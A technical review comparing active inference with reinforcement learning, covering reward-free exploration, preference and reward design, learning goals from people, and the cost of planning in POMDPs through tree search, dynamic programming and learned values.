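*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays episodes in which it sees states but no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and, without acting in the world again, must compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The exploration data must be good enough to do this for any reward function, including one that an adversary chose to make the task hard.

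Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and time step, pretend that being in that state at that step pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this invented reward and keep the policies it produces.
2. Play many more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the collection, and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from these records.
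4. When the real reward function arrives, use the estimates to plan.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so no agent could learn much about them. The algorithm ignores any state that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because such a state can hardly affect the total reward.

The number of episodes needed depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A and the horizon H. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) compares the best known results for problems whose transition probabilities can differ from step to step. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and covers small values of ε.

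| What the agent knows about the reward while it explores | Episodes required |
|---|---|
| It will come from a fairly small, known set | H³SA / ε² |
| Nothing | H³S²A / ε² |

Earlier researchers had found an algorithm that achieves the second figure, and Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Knowing nothing about the reward therefore multiplies the requirement by roughly the number of states. With one known reward, the agent only has to estimate how good the next state will be on average after each action, but to prepare for every possible reward, it has to estimate the probability of each possible next state.

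Ridel and Cohen explain that a good exploration policy maximises the sum of ln(probability of a visit) over all states, actions and steps. Maximising the entropy of the visits instead gives much less weight to rarely visited states. If the probability of visiting a state falls from 1% to 0.01%, the state's contribution to the entropy falls by only 0.045 nats, whereas the logarithm falls by 4.6. Jin and colleagues calculate that the number of episodes an earlier maximum-entropy algorithm needs would grow with the fifth power of S.

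These guarantees apply when the agent can see the state and there are few enough states to list. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers larger problems whose transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known parts. The number of episodes needed then grows with the square of the number of weights. The paper also cites a proof that under a weaker assumption, that only the optimal action values are linear, the number of episodes can grow exponentially with the horizon.

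A flat-preference agent also collects data about transitions through its novelty term, but the EFE formula does not bound the number of episodes the agent will need. Active inference can also separate learning from goal-seeking. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) presents an agent with one preference distribution for learning its world model and another for reaching a particular goal.

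### When the agent cannot see where it has been

Hidden states make exploration harder to measure. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that should cover a whole area but sees only what its sensors and cameras show. If the robot maximises the variety of its observations, it can do so by turning its camera in every direction while staying in one place.

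The robot could instead maximise the variety of states it believes it has visited, but this creates what Zamboni and colleagues call the *hallucination problem*. Suppose the robot stands still in the dark and gives each of two rooms a probability of 50%. By its own estimate, it has divided its time equally between the rooms, so it gets the maximum score of 0.693 nats without finding out where it is. To correct this, they subtract a penalty for uncertain beliefs. In simulations where the agent had a good approximation of the belief, this version did nearly as well as one that measured the variety of the true states.

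The remedy makes the objective resemble epistemic value. Standing in the dark has no epistemic value because it doesn't reduce the robot's uncertainty. But epistemic value is also zero in a room the robot is already certain about, so epistemic value alone does not make the robot cover the area.

*Provably Efficient UCB-type Algorithms For Learning Predictive State Representations* (2023) extends reward-free exploration to hidden states in another way, using *predictive state representations*. These describe the current situation by the probabilities of future observations instead of by a belief about hidden states. Previous reward-free algorithms for this setting generally required too much computation to run.

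### Skills, control and variety

Other methods aim to learn behaviour that will be useful whatever the later goal is. In *skill discovery*, the agent learns a set of distinct behaviours. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach et al., 2018) introduced a well-known version. The agent draws a skill number at random at the start of each episode, and a separate network predicts the number from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is ln(probability the network gives to the correct number) − ln(probability of guessing it by chance). With four equally likely skills, the reward is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, when the network is certain of the correct skill, and zero when it gives all four the same probability.

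Once a goal exists, the designer can pick the most suitable skill or train it further. Unlike reward-free exploration, this approach does not guarantee that any skill will be close to the best policy. For example, four skills that each go to a different corner of a room are easy to tell apart, but none is much use if the task is in the middle.

*Empowerment* measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe. It is the largest mutual information the agent can create between its next n actions and the observation that follows them. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can choose between. With n = 1 on the 3×3 frozen lake, an agent in the middle can reach four squares, so its empowerment is ln 4. In the starting corner, two of the four moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are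 three possible results and its empowerment is ln 3. Empowerment is zero on the hole and frisbee squares because the agent cannot leave them. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids the frisbee as much as the hole.

The *maximum occupancy principle* tells an agent to make its future paths as varied as possible. In the form that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested in September 2026, only the variety of actions counts, and the value of an observable state s with belief b is

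V(s, b) = ln Σₐ exp(γ E[V(s′, b′)])

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can always choose freely among five actions has a value of ln 5 / 0.1, or 16.1 nats. A dead agent has no choices, so its value is zero. The agent therefore looks for food when it is hungry, although its objective has no term for food.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared this agent with active inference and empowerment on a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each move uses one unit of energy and a meal restores 15. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The active inference agent used sophisticated inference and had equal preferences for all states except running out of energy, which had a lower preference.

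The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two sources and explored more when it had plenty of energy. The active inference agent usually settled beside one source and lived for a long time. Its behaviour depended on a parameter that sets how consistently it picks the best action. Raising this parameter from 0.5 to 10 lengthened its life but cut the entropy of the squares it visited from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent switched between sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

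The ambiguity term helps explain why the active inference agent stayed put. Away from the food, its readings for both sources are as random as coin tosses, with a total entropy of 1.386 nats. Standing on a source makes one reading exact and halves the entropy, so the agent gains 0.693 nats for every step it spends there, whether or not it is hungry.

The comparison favours the maximum occupancy agent in one respect, because that agent maximises something close to variety of movement. A designer who cared only about survival might choose the active inference agent. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the sources are eight moves apart. The maximum occupancy agent has no stated preferences, but its behaviour still depends on the designer's choices, such as which states end its freedom to act and how much it discounts the future.

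### Writing a goal as a preference

None of these methods would make a robot tidy a kitchen in particular, so somebody who wants that still has to communicate the goal. Sajid and colleagues suggest that this is easier with preferences than with rewards, and ask whether a thermostat should get a reward only for turning on the heating in winter. That reward function would be poor because it rewards an action instead of a result. A reward for keeping the room near 20°C avoids this problem, and so does a preference for observing 20°C. Both would fail in the same way if the agent could warm the thermometer instead of the room.

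In December 2025, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri compared ways to design preferences in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Their agents had four moves to get from one corner of a 3×3 grid to the opposite one, and had to learn where each move leads. The preferences were over squares, which the agents could see. A *hard* preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* one spreads it according to distance from that square. A *shaped* preference sets a different target for each step, so it describes a route. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes.

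| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, goal only | At least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes; at the goal 15% of the time |
| Hard, goal only | At least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes; at the goal 14.2% of the time |

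An agent can be at the goal for at most one of the five time steps in an episode, so the last two figures mean that agents succeeded in roughly 75% and 71% of episodes. With only ten agents of each kind, that difference is weak evidence for soft preferences. Without shaping, success also dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering.

Torresan and colleagues found an unexpected cause for the failures. Agents that knew only the final goal sometimes scored rarely tried plans better than plans that worked. This happens because the risk term measures the divergence between the predicted and preferred distributions, and a vague prediction can be closer to a sharp preference than a precise prediction of a different state.

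To see how strong the effect can be, suppose a hard preference assigns a probability of 92% to the goal square and 1% to each of the other eight. Under a soft preference, a square's probability falls by a factor of e for every move away from the goal. The agent compares a familiar route to the goal with four moves whose results it cannot predict at all. The table gives the total risk in nats, where lower is better.

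| Preference | Familiar route to the goal | Four unpredictable moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, goal only | 13.90 | 7.62 |
| Soft, goal only | 9.26 | 2.47 |
| Hard, shaped | 0.33 | 7.62 |

Without shaping, the familiar route incurs a large penalty for the three steps the agent is certain it will spend away from the goal, so the unpredictable plan scores better. Shaping removes the problem by making every square on the familiar route a target. Torresan and colleagues recommend soft preferences as another way to limit the effect, but softening does not remove it in this example.

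The attraction to unfamiliar plans also has a benefit. Agents without shaping learned more about the grid and eventually found all six routes to the goal, whereas shaped agents kept to one. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this extra knowledge could help if something blocked a route, but they did not test this.

### Is a preference a reward renamed?

Torresan and colleagues write that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Hard preferences correspond to sparse rewards, soft preferences to dense rewards, and goal shaping to reward shaping. The exponential conversion supports this claim because it turns any reward over a finite set of outcomes into a preference distribution, from which the reward can be recovered up to a constant.

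The two kinds of agent can still use the same information differently. If a reward maximiser's reward is the logarithm of the hard preference for the goal alone, the familiar route earns −13.90 and the unpredictable plan −16.41, so the maximiser takes the familiar route. An agent that minimises risk does not, because higher entropy in the prediction also lowers risk. EFE therefore differs from expected reward, even though a preference is equivalent to a reward.

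This largely undermines the claim that active inference needs no reward function. An active inference agent can explore with flat preferences, but reward-free exploration and empowerment also work without an external reward. For any particular task, the designer still has to specify what the agent should achieve, such as what counts as a tidy kitchen. Putting the goal inside the generative model may make the software more uniform, but it doesn't remove that step. De Vries lists avoiding "a separate reward-design layer" among the advantages of active inference, yet his account of how to build an agent assumes that the practitioner specifies the preference model.

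### Learning the goal from people

People who cannot write a goal down may be able to demonstrate it. An active inference agent can learn preferences by counting what an expert observes, rather than its own outcomes as the hole-preferring agent did. R-AIF's learned preferences are a more elaborate version of the same idea. The subtitle of Shin, Kim and Hwang's 2022 paper on learning preferences from experts, "Designing a Reward with Active Inference", makes the link to rewards explicit.

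Counting can teach an agent the wrong preferences, because experts also observe things they don't want. Suppose the only path to a shop is muddy, and an expert walks it ten times. If the agent starts with a count of 1 for mud and 1 for a dry bridge, it ends up preferring mud by ln 11, or about 2.4 nats. That preference still favors the muddy path after a bridge opens.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids this by inferring which reward function would explain the expert's choices, given the alternatives the expert had. If the expert walks through mud to a shop because there is no other path, we can infer only that the shop was worth the walk. However, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good.

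*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for each candidate reward function R and updates it after each choice:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R), with P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q_R(s, a))

Q_R(s, a) is the most reward the expert could expect after taking action a in state s if R were correct, and β sets how reliably the expert chooses the better action. Suppose a customer prefers either coffee or tea by one point, and the agent thinks both equally likely. With β = 1, a coffee lover picks coffee 73% of the time and a tea lover picks it 27% of the time. After the customer chooses coffee once, the agent is 73% sure the customer prefers it, and after three coffees it is 95% sure.

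Some goals are hard even to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better one. They trained a network to give each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, so that

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximised the learned reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Developers later used the same approach to train language models.

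The formula fits prior preferences as well as it fits rewards. If people choose one outcome over another 73% of the time, the estimated difference in reward is 1, and the prior preference would assign the two outcomes probabilities of 73% and 27%. The comparisons also supply a scale in nats, but that scale measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from the rate at which they would give up good outcomes for information.

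### Can a reward maximiser doubt its reward?

de Vries argues that standard reinforcement learning gives an agent no principled way to settle doubts about its own reward function, because that function lies outside the agent's inference. He accepts that Bayesian reinforcement learning and POMDP methods can represent uncertainty, but he regards this as an addition to the basic framework.

An agent can be uncertain about how much reward an action will bring, or about whether its reward function captures what people want. Bayesian reinforcement learning deals with the first kind of uncertainty. The Bayesian learner in Sajid and colleagues' experiment, for example, had a prior distribution over its reward function and updated it whenever it found the frisbee or the hole. These updates did not address whether finding the frisbee was the right aim.

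In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to infer it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). If the robot takes the person's behaviour as fixed, the problem becomes a POMDP in which the unknown reward function is part of the hidden state.

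Tiger becomes an example of uncertainty about the reward if we change the labels. A robot has to throw away one of two boxes, and its owner needs the papers in one of them. Throwing away the right box is worth 10 points and the wrong one −100. The robot can ask which box to keep, but it loses 1 point per question for trying the owner's patience, and the owner gives the right answer 85% of the time. The best policy, as in one-shot Tiger, is to ask until the owner has given one answer three more times than the other. This takes 4.24 questions on average, and the robot then throws away the right box 99.5% of the time. It maximises expected reward throughout, and it asks because it is uncertain what the reward is.

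de Vries's criticism is therefore fair to an agent with a single fixed reward function, but not to reinforcement learning in general. It also applies to active inference with a fixed preference distribution, because that agent has no doubts about its preferences either. Either agent can represent such doubt if the designer turns the goal into an unknown quantity and specifies what counts as evidence about it.

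What an agent treats as evidence about its preferences matters more than whether it uses active inference or reinforcement learning. An agent that learns its preferences from Dirichlet counts uses its own past outcomes as evidence, so the owner's answers would not change those preferences. An active inference agent could instead use the model of the owner that the robot uses in the assistance game, and epistemic value would give it a further reason to ask the owner questions.

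Both agents would also depend on that model being right. The calculation for the boxes assumes that the owner's mistakes are independent. If the owner has misunderstood the question, every answer may be wrong in the same way, and after three such answers the robot will be 99.5% sure of the wrong box.

### Agents that form their own goals

Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games assume that somebody already has the right goal in mind. An agent meant to form its own goals has no such goal to discover, so its own experience is a more reasonable source of evidence.

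The 2021 study in which agents learned preferences on FrozenLake also tested them in a small 3D world. Agents in a constant environment developed fixed preferences, while those in a changing environment stayed unsure of their preferences and kept exploring. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between exploration and satisfying preferences.

A simple example with counts shows how such a trade-off can arise. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for each of three outcomes. If it then observes the same outcome 30 times, its preferences assign that outcome a probability of 94%, and its log probability is 3.4 nats higher than that of each other outcome. If it instead observes each outcome ten times, its preferences remain equal and only curiosity guides it.

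How long such an agent explores therefore depends on how varied its experience has been, not on whether better options exist. In a stable world, an animal like this could settle for the first adequate food it found and never discover better food nearby. Real animals do not start with equal counts, because they inherit hunger, thirst and pain. De Vries suggests that natural selection shaped the kinds of model an organism can have. For engineered agents, he proposes that designers specify only broad aims, such as the state in which a cleaning robot should leave a room, and let the agent learn the rest of its model. The designer would still choose the final goal, but the agent could form its own intermediate goals.

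## What does it cost to consider every plan, and how is that avoided?

The most direct way for an agent to find actions that reach its goal is to score every possible plan. On the frozen lake, an episode lasts up to 15 moves with four options each, so there are 4¹⁵ plans, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that scored a million plans per second would need about 18 minutes before the first move. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues, 2021) explains that this exhaustive scoring has confined most active inference agents to small problems.

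### Plans, policies and paths

The Tiger agent has three actions and receives one of two observations after each. The table shows how the amount of work grows with the number of steps.

| Steps | Plans | Policies that react to observations | Action–observation paths | Action values, if equal beliefs share an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 36 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,187 | 216 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 14,348,907 | 1,296 | 48 |
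| 10 | 59,049 | about 10⁴⁸⁸ | 60,466,176 | 300 |

With three actions to choose from at each step, there are 3⁴ = 81 four-step plans. A policy needs an action for every sequence of observations. If there are two possible observations after each action, a policy must specify one first action, two second actions, four third actions and eight fourth actions. That makes 15 choices with three options each, so there are 3¹⁵ policies, or about 14 million.

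A tree search finds the best of these 14.3 million policies without listing them. It follows every combination of action and observation, at most 6⁴ = 1,296 paths, then works back from the ends, keeping the best action at each point. The choice after a growl from the left does not depend on what the agent would do after a growl from the right, so the search can make the two choices separately.

Many paths also lead to the same belief. Before the fourth action, one side can lead the other by at most three growls, so only seven beliefs are possible. Storing one entry per belief and step leaves 48 action values to calculate. Tiger is unusually well suited to this because opposing growls cancel exactly. In most problems, different histories rarely produce the same belief.

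Scoring fixed plans takes less computation than following every path, but it ignores the agent's ability to react to what it observes. Over four steps of Tiger, the best fixed plan is to listen four times, which scores −4, while the best policy has an expected score of 2.42.

In a 2026 version of their work on planning as inference, de Vries and colleagues built a small maze to test this weakness. The agent must finish on the correct square, which a cue reveals. Leaving the cue puts the agent on one of five squares at random, so the right final move depends on where it lands. The reward is 1 for finishing on the correct square, −1 for finishing on a wrong one, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. A fixed plan that visits the cue has a one-in-five chance of ending correctly, for an expected reward of −0.6, while a policy that chooses the final move after seeing where the agent lands can get a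 reward of 1 every time.

| Agent | Visited the cue | Finished correctly |
|---|---|---|
| EFE, scoring fixed plans | 66% | 61% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% |
| New method of de Vries and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The first agent replans after every move, so it usually succeeded once it had seen the cue. It failed mainly because it gave a low value to visiting the cue in the first place. An exact version of sophisticated inference should find the best policy in a maze this small, so the tested version's 6% failure rate probably comes from approximations in the software.

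### How hard the exact problem is

No known method plans efficiently in every POMDP. Solving one exactly over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as Cooper and Velasquez note. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Tree search, for example, can save memory by following one path at a time, recording the result and reusing the memory for the next path, but the number of paths still grows exponentially. "Complete" means that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into this one. A fast general POMDP solver could therefore be used to solve all of them quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

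Planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. Discounting makes good approximations possible because distant rewards add little to the total. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 90 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value.

These limits also apply to active inference. If the rewards are large enough, the information term in sophisticated inference can only break ties, so an exact solution would also solve the ordinary POMDP. Cooper and Velasquez could search two steps ahead in RockSample with 11 rocks, but three steps took too much computation. Practical methods have to give up some accuracy, some generality or some of the agent's ability to react.

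### How reinforcement learning avoids listing plans

When the agent can see the state, it can use the Bellman equation to compute one value for each state, action and step instead of evaluating every plan. The frozen lake has nine squares, four actions and 15 steps, so the agent evaluates 9 × 4 × 15 = 540 values rather than 1.07 billion plans. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, using later values to compute earlier ones. Researchers call each update a *Bellman backup*.

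When the state is hidden, the values belong to beliefs, and there are infinitely many of those. Fortunately, the value function has a simple shape. Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one step remaining,

V(b) = max(−1, 110b − 100, 10 − 110b)

The three expressions are the expected rewards for listening, opening the right door and opening the left door. Each is a straight line in b. With more steps, each policy still contributes one line. An exact solver for Tiger could generate 3 lines for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four, although it can discard any line that is never the highest.

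*Point-based solvers*, such as SARSOP, sample beliefs that the agent might reach and keep only the best line at each one. A sample of 100 beliefs needs at most 100 lines, and those lines also give an estimate for every belief in between. The solver does this work before the agent acts. Maisto and colleagues describe SARSOP as fast and accurate on moderately large problems but severely limited on very large ones.

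*Monte Carlo tree search* works while the agent is acting, and spends its effort on the current belief. POMCP, the best-known version for POMDPs, repeats four steps:

1. It draws a possible hidden state from the belief, which it stores as a collection of sampled states.
2. It simulates actions and observations from there. Wherever the tree already has an entry, it picks the action with the highest Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the action's average result so far, N is the number of simulations that reached this point, and n is the number that chose this action.
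3. When the simulation reaches a new point, POMCP adds it to the tree and completes the run with a simple or random policy.
4. It updates the averages along the path.

The square-root term makes POMCP retry actions it has rarely simulated. Suppose 90 of 100 simulations began by listening, with an average result of 2, and five began by opening the left door, with an average of −40. If c is 110, the term adds 24.9 to listening and 105.6 to the left door, giving scores of 26.9 and 65.6. The search will therefore try a door again, in case the first five results were unlucky.

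Planning is still difficult when there are many possible observations. With four actions and 100 possible observations, a three-step tree has 64 million paths. Maisto and colleagues point out that POMCP has to visit each possible observation at least once. Another planner, DESPOT, fixes a set of random scenarios in advance and searches only the observations that occur in them. With 500 scenarios, the same tree has at most 4³ × 500 = 32,000 paths.

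Learned methods do most of their computation during training. Once Q-learning has estimated the values of actions, the agent only has to compare those of the available actions. Dreamer's trained policy network also chooses an action without searching.

### Pruning and tree search in active inference

The simplest way to avoid considering every plan in active inference is to drop unpromising branches, as sophisticated inference does when an action's probability falls below a threshold. If this leaves two of the four actions at every step on the frozen lake, the number of 15-step plans falls from 1.07 billion to 32,768. But the number still grows exponentially with plan length, and reaches 1.07 billion again at 30 steps.

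Fountas, Mediano and colleagues brought Monte Carlo tree search to deep active inference in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020). Their agent takes images as input, and one network predicts the next hidden state. Fountas and colleagues compare a second network to a habit because it learns to copy the planner's choices. The search uses this habit network to decide which branches to examine, and the agent can also act from the habit network alone, without searching. AlphaGo Zero, a reinforcement learning program for the game of Go, combines search with a learned policy in much the same way.

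On the dSprites task, producing the learning curves took about four days per agent with the full search, compared with 10 hours when the agent looked one step ahead or acted on habit. The search can stop early if the share of simulations that favour the leading action exceeds an equal split among the actions by a set margin. Performance on dSprites peaked at a margin of about 0.8. With four actions, an equal split is 0.25 and the largest possible margin is 0.75, so under the published formula the agent did best when the search never stopped early.

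Fountas and colleagues also compared versions of their agent with and without the information terms, this time looking only one step ahead. All versions collected similar rewards, but those with the information terms explored more. The researchers say it is unclear whether the full expected free energy (EFE) has any advantage when the aim is only to maximise reward. Champion and colleagues explain that the agent uses tree search because calculating the exact prior over its actions would be intractable.

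Maisto and colleagues developed a similar search for problems with a known model, and first tested it on a problem where an early reward acts as a trap. At each of D steps, the agent can stop and collect a reward or continue. The reward for stopping is almost 1 at the start and smaller at every later step, but the reward for continuing to the end is exactly 1. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search tends to stop early because most random continuations lead to smaller rewards. With 5,000 simulations, it already had difficulty at D = 10. The active inference search reached the end, although less reliably as D grew to 1,000.

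Epistemic value cannot explain this success, because the agent sees the state and each action has only one possible result. To evaluate a new point, POMCP and its relatives finish the run with random actions, while the active inference search scores the point directly. Bellman backups would solve the trap exactly with one comparison per step, even at D = 1,000.

Maisto and colleagues argue that EFE settles the balance between exploring and exploiting, which other tree searches handle with rules of thumb. But epistemic value measures how much the agent would learn about the world, whereas the square-root bonus in POMCP compensates for uncertainty in the planner's own estimates. A planner needs this second kind of exploration even in a fully visible world. The active inference search uses a visit-count term with an adjustable weight to provide it, and raising that weight from 1 to 5 lowered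 the search's score on RockSample.

On RockSample, the agent searched about 19 steps ahead. With 13 actions, there are more than 10²¹ plans of that length, yet the agent needed only about 1,350 simulations per move. The table gives average discounted rewards, so they can't be compared with Cooper and Velasquez's scores.

| Planner | 8 rocks | 11 rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference tree search | 18.55 | 15.84 |
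| Active inference tree search, no hand-written guidance | 13.43 | 6.15 |
| POMCP | 16.80 | 18.64 |
| DESPOT | 20.93 | 21.75 |
| SARSOP | 21.47 | 21.56 |

The active inference search beat POMCP on the smaller problem and lost to it on the larger one. DESPOT and SARSOP did better on both. The hand-written guidance favours checking rocks with conflicting readings, approaching rocks that look good and leaving once the work is done. Without it, memory limits also forced the agent to plan fewer steps ahead, so the drop in the second row reflects both changes. Maisto and colleagues add that their agent was not designed to maximise discounted reward, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

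Their tree is small partly because it branches on actions and not on observations. Four actions over three steps give 64 paths, however many observations are possible. But the planner predicts only one average belief for each sequence of actions, so it scores fixed plans and doesn't account for how later observations would change its actions. The information term and the hand-written guidance have to compensate for this.

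*Branching-time active inference*, the method that competed with POMCP on the larger frozen lakes, makes the search tree part of the generative model. When the planner considers an action, it adds the resulting future state and observation to the model, updates its beliefs about them and passes the EFE back towards the present. It expands only the promising branches, so the amount of computation depends on the number of expansions rather than the number of possible plans.

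### Dynamic programming

*On efficient computation in active inference* applies the Bellman equation to EFE. The planner works backwards from the last step, using the scores for each step's actions to score those at the step before. This works for EFE as it does for rewards because EFE adds up over time. On a grid with 497 usable squares and four actions, the planner computes 1,988 values for each step it looks ahead. That is about 200,000 values over 100 steps, whereas considering every plan would mean scoring 4¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁰, plans.

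A long horizon also simplifies the choice of preferences, because an agent that can plan all the way to the goal needs a preference only for the goal. An agent that can plan only a few steps ahead needs intermediate preferences to guide it along the way. The paper uses *Z-learning*, a method from control theory, to learn these preferences, which indicate how promising each state is, as a value function does.

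The savings depend on having a short list of situations. When the agent sees the state, that list is the set of states. In Tiger, a table with one row for each position of the tiger would be small, but it would have the same flaw as QMDP. A correct table needs rows for beliefs, which brings back the original problem.

### Splitting the horizon into steps

De Vries and colleagues turn planning into fitting a probability distribution over future observations, states, actions and model parameters. They first did this with one large table. For a T-maze with five locations, four actions, two observations and two possible reward positions, the table needs 180,256 numbers to cover four steps.

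They then split the distribution into separate factors for each step, including one that gives the next action for each current state. On the T-maze, this would take 962 numbers over four steps and 4,802 over 20 steps, so the count grows linearly with the horizon. A single table over 20 steps would need about 10²⁶. The actions depend only on the current state, as in the RockSample test by Nuijten and colleagues, so the epistemic terms still have to give the agent a reason to look for a cue.

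In the DoorKey task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a 3×3 area. Planning 20 steps ahead, the method succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes and took 30.7 steps on average. Without the epistemic terms, which favour seeking information, it also succeeded in 89% and took 27.3 steps. The terms didn't help because the agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around. Ordinary inference, which overestimates how often chance events turn out well, succeeded in only 4%.

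Splitting the horizon reduces memory use, but planning still takes a lot of computation. In DoorKey, the agent runs 3,000 optimisation steps before every move, and an episode can last 35 moves. These experiments use gradient descent, which adjusts all the numbers together. De Vries and colleagues had proposed *message passing* in 2025, where each part of the model updates its beliefs using summaries from neighbouring parts. They argue that such a planner could stop at any time and still return a usable answer, unlike hand-designed search procedures. However, Monte Carlo tree search can also stop after any simulation and return the best action found so far.

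### Learned values

*Distributional Active Inference* comes closest to reinforcement learning. Its agent uses Bellman backups to learn a distribution over the total future reward that follows each action, and a policy network picks the action with the highest average. The agent does not search through plans or learn a model that predicts the next state. An encoder groups states with similar consequences, so the agent can reuse what it learns in one state when it reaches another in the same group.

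The researchers tested it on 19 simulated control tasks with soft robots, walking robots and robots that see only images. They ranked the methods on each task, with 1 as the best. One baseline is the same algorithm without the active inference component.

| Average rank by final reward | Soft robots | Walking robots | Robots with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional active inference | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
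| Same algorithm without that component | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| DSAC, another distributional method | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The extra component added about 12% to the running time. Because the first two rows differ only in that component, they give better evidence of its benefit than a comparison with an unrelated algorithm would. But the paper acknowledges that the agent has no explicit EFE and no separate term for information. The formal setting also assumes the agent sees the state. The results therefore support a new way of learning values but do not test whether epistemic value helps an agent plan under uncertainty.

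### Planning time and training data

A planner with a known model can act well without any experience but has to calculate before each move, whereas a learned policy needs long training and then responds almost at once. If training takes ten hours of computing and then saves one second per move, it reduces total computing time only after 36,000 moves. Training therefore suits a video game or a factory robot, which makes many moves, while planning suits a bridge inspector who makes a few hundred expensive decisions.

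Training takes computing time, and it can also damage a physical robot. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without harm, but a real one would break. Practising in a learned model helps, but errors in the model build up over long plans. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step prediction is right 82% of the time and a 100-step prediction only 37%. Learned values avoid such long chains of predictions, although they can also contain errors.

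Planning has an advantage when goals change. If the frisbee moves to a known square, a planner needs only a new preference or reward function. An agent with a policy trained for the old square has to learn again, unless its training included different goals. When goals change and decisions must be fast, it often makes sense to combine learning and planning. The agent uses learned values or habits to choose what to consider, then corrects them with a short search. Fountas and colleagues' agent and AlphaGo Zero both work this way.

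These trade-offs exist in both frameworks. An active inference agent that scores every plan will choose actions more slowly than a trained Q-learning agent, but it will need less data if it starts with the correct model. Neither result is much evidence about the difference between reward and EFE.

### What remains after borrowing these methods

An active inference agent that uses Bellman backups, tree search or learned values plans in essentially the same way as a reinforcement learner. The remaining difference is the quantity it adds up at each step, particularly the term for information. Some of the faster methods, such as distributional active inference, omit even that term.

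Keeping the information term can also cause problems for point-based solvers. These solvers represent value as the highest of several straight lines, which can approximate any convex curve. Information gain is concave, so adding it at every step can make the value function non-convex.

In some problems there is a way around this. If the hidden state never changes and there is no discounting, the gains from successive observations add up to the total fall in uncertainty:

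total expected information gain = H(b₀) − E[H(b_end)]

Here b₀ is the first belief and b_end is the belief when the agent makes its final decision. In one-shot Tiger, an agent that waits until it has heard three more growls from one door than from the other gains 0.693 − 0.034 = 0.659 nats, however many growls that takes. The solver can leave out the bonus for each growl and subtract the remaining uncertainty once, when the agent opens a door. Because −H(b) is convex, straight lines can approximate it as closely as necessary.

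This does not work in the restarting version of Tiger, where uncertainty returns each time the agent opens a door. Tree search and learned values can both still include the information term there. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis used learned values. Their method keeps the distinctive part of active inference without scoring every plan, but it needs enough experience to train a model of beliefs.
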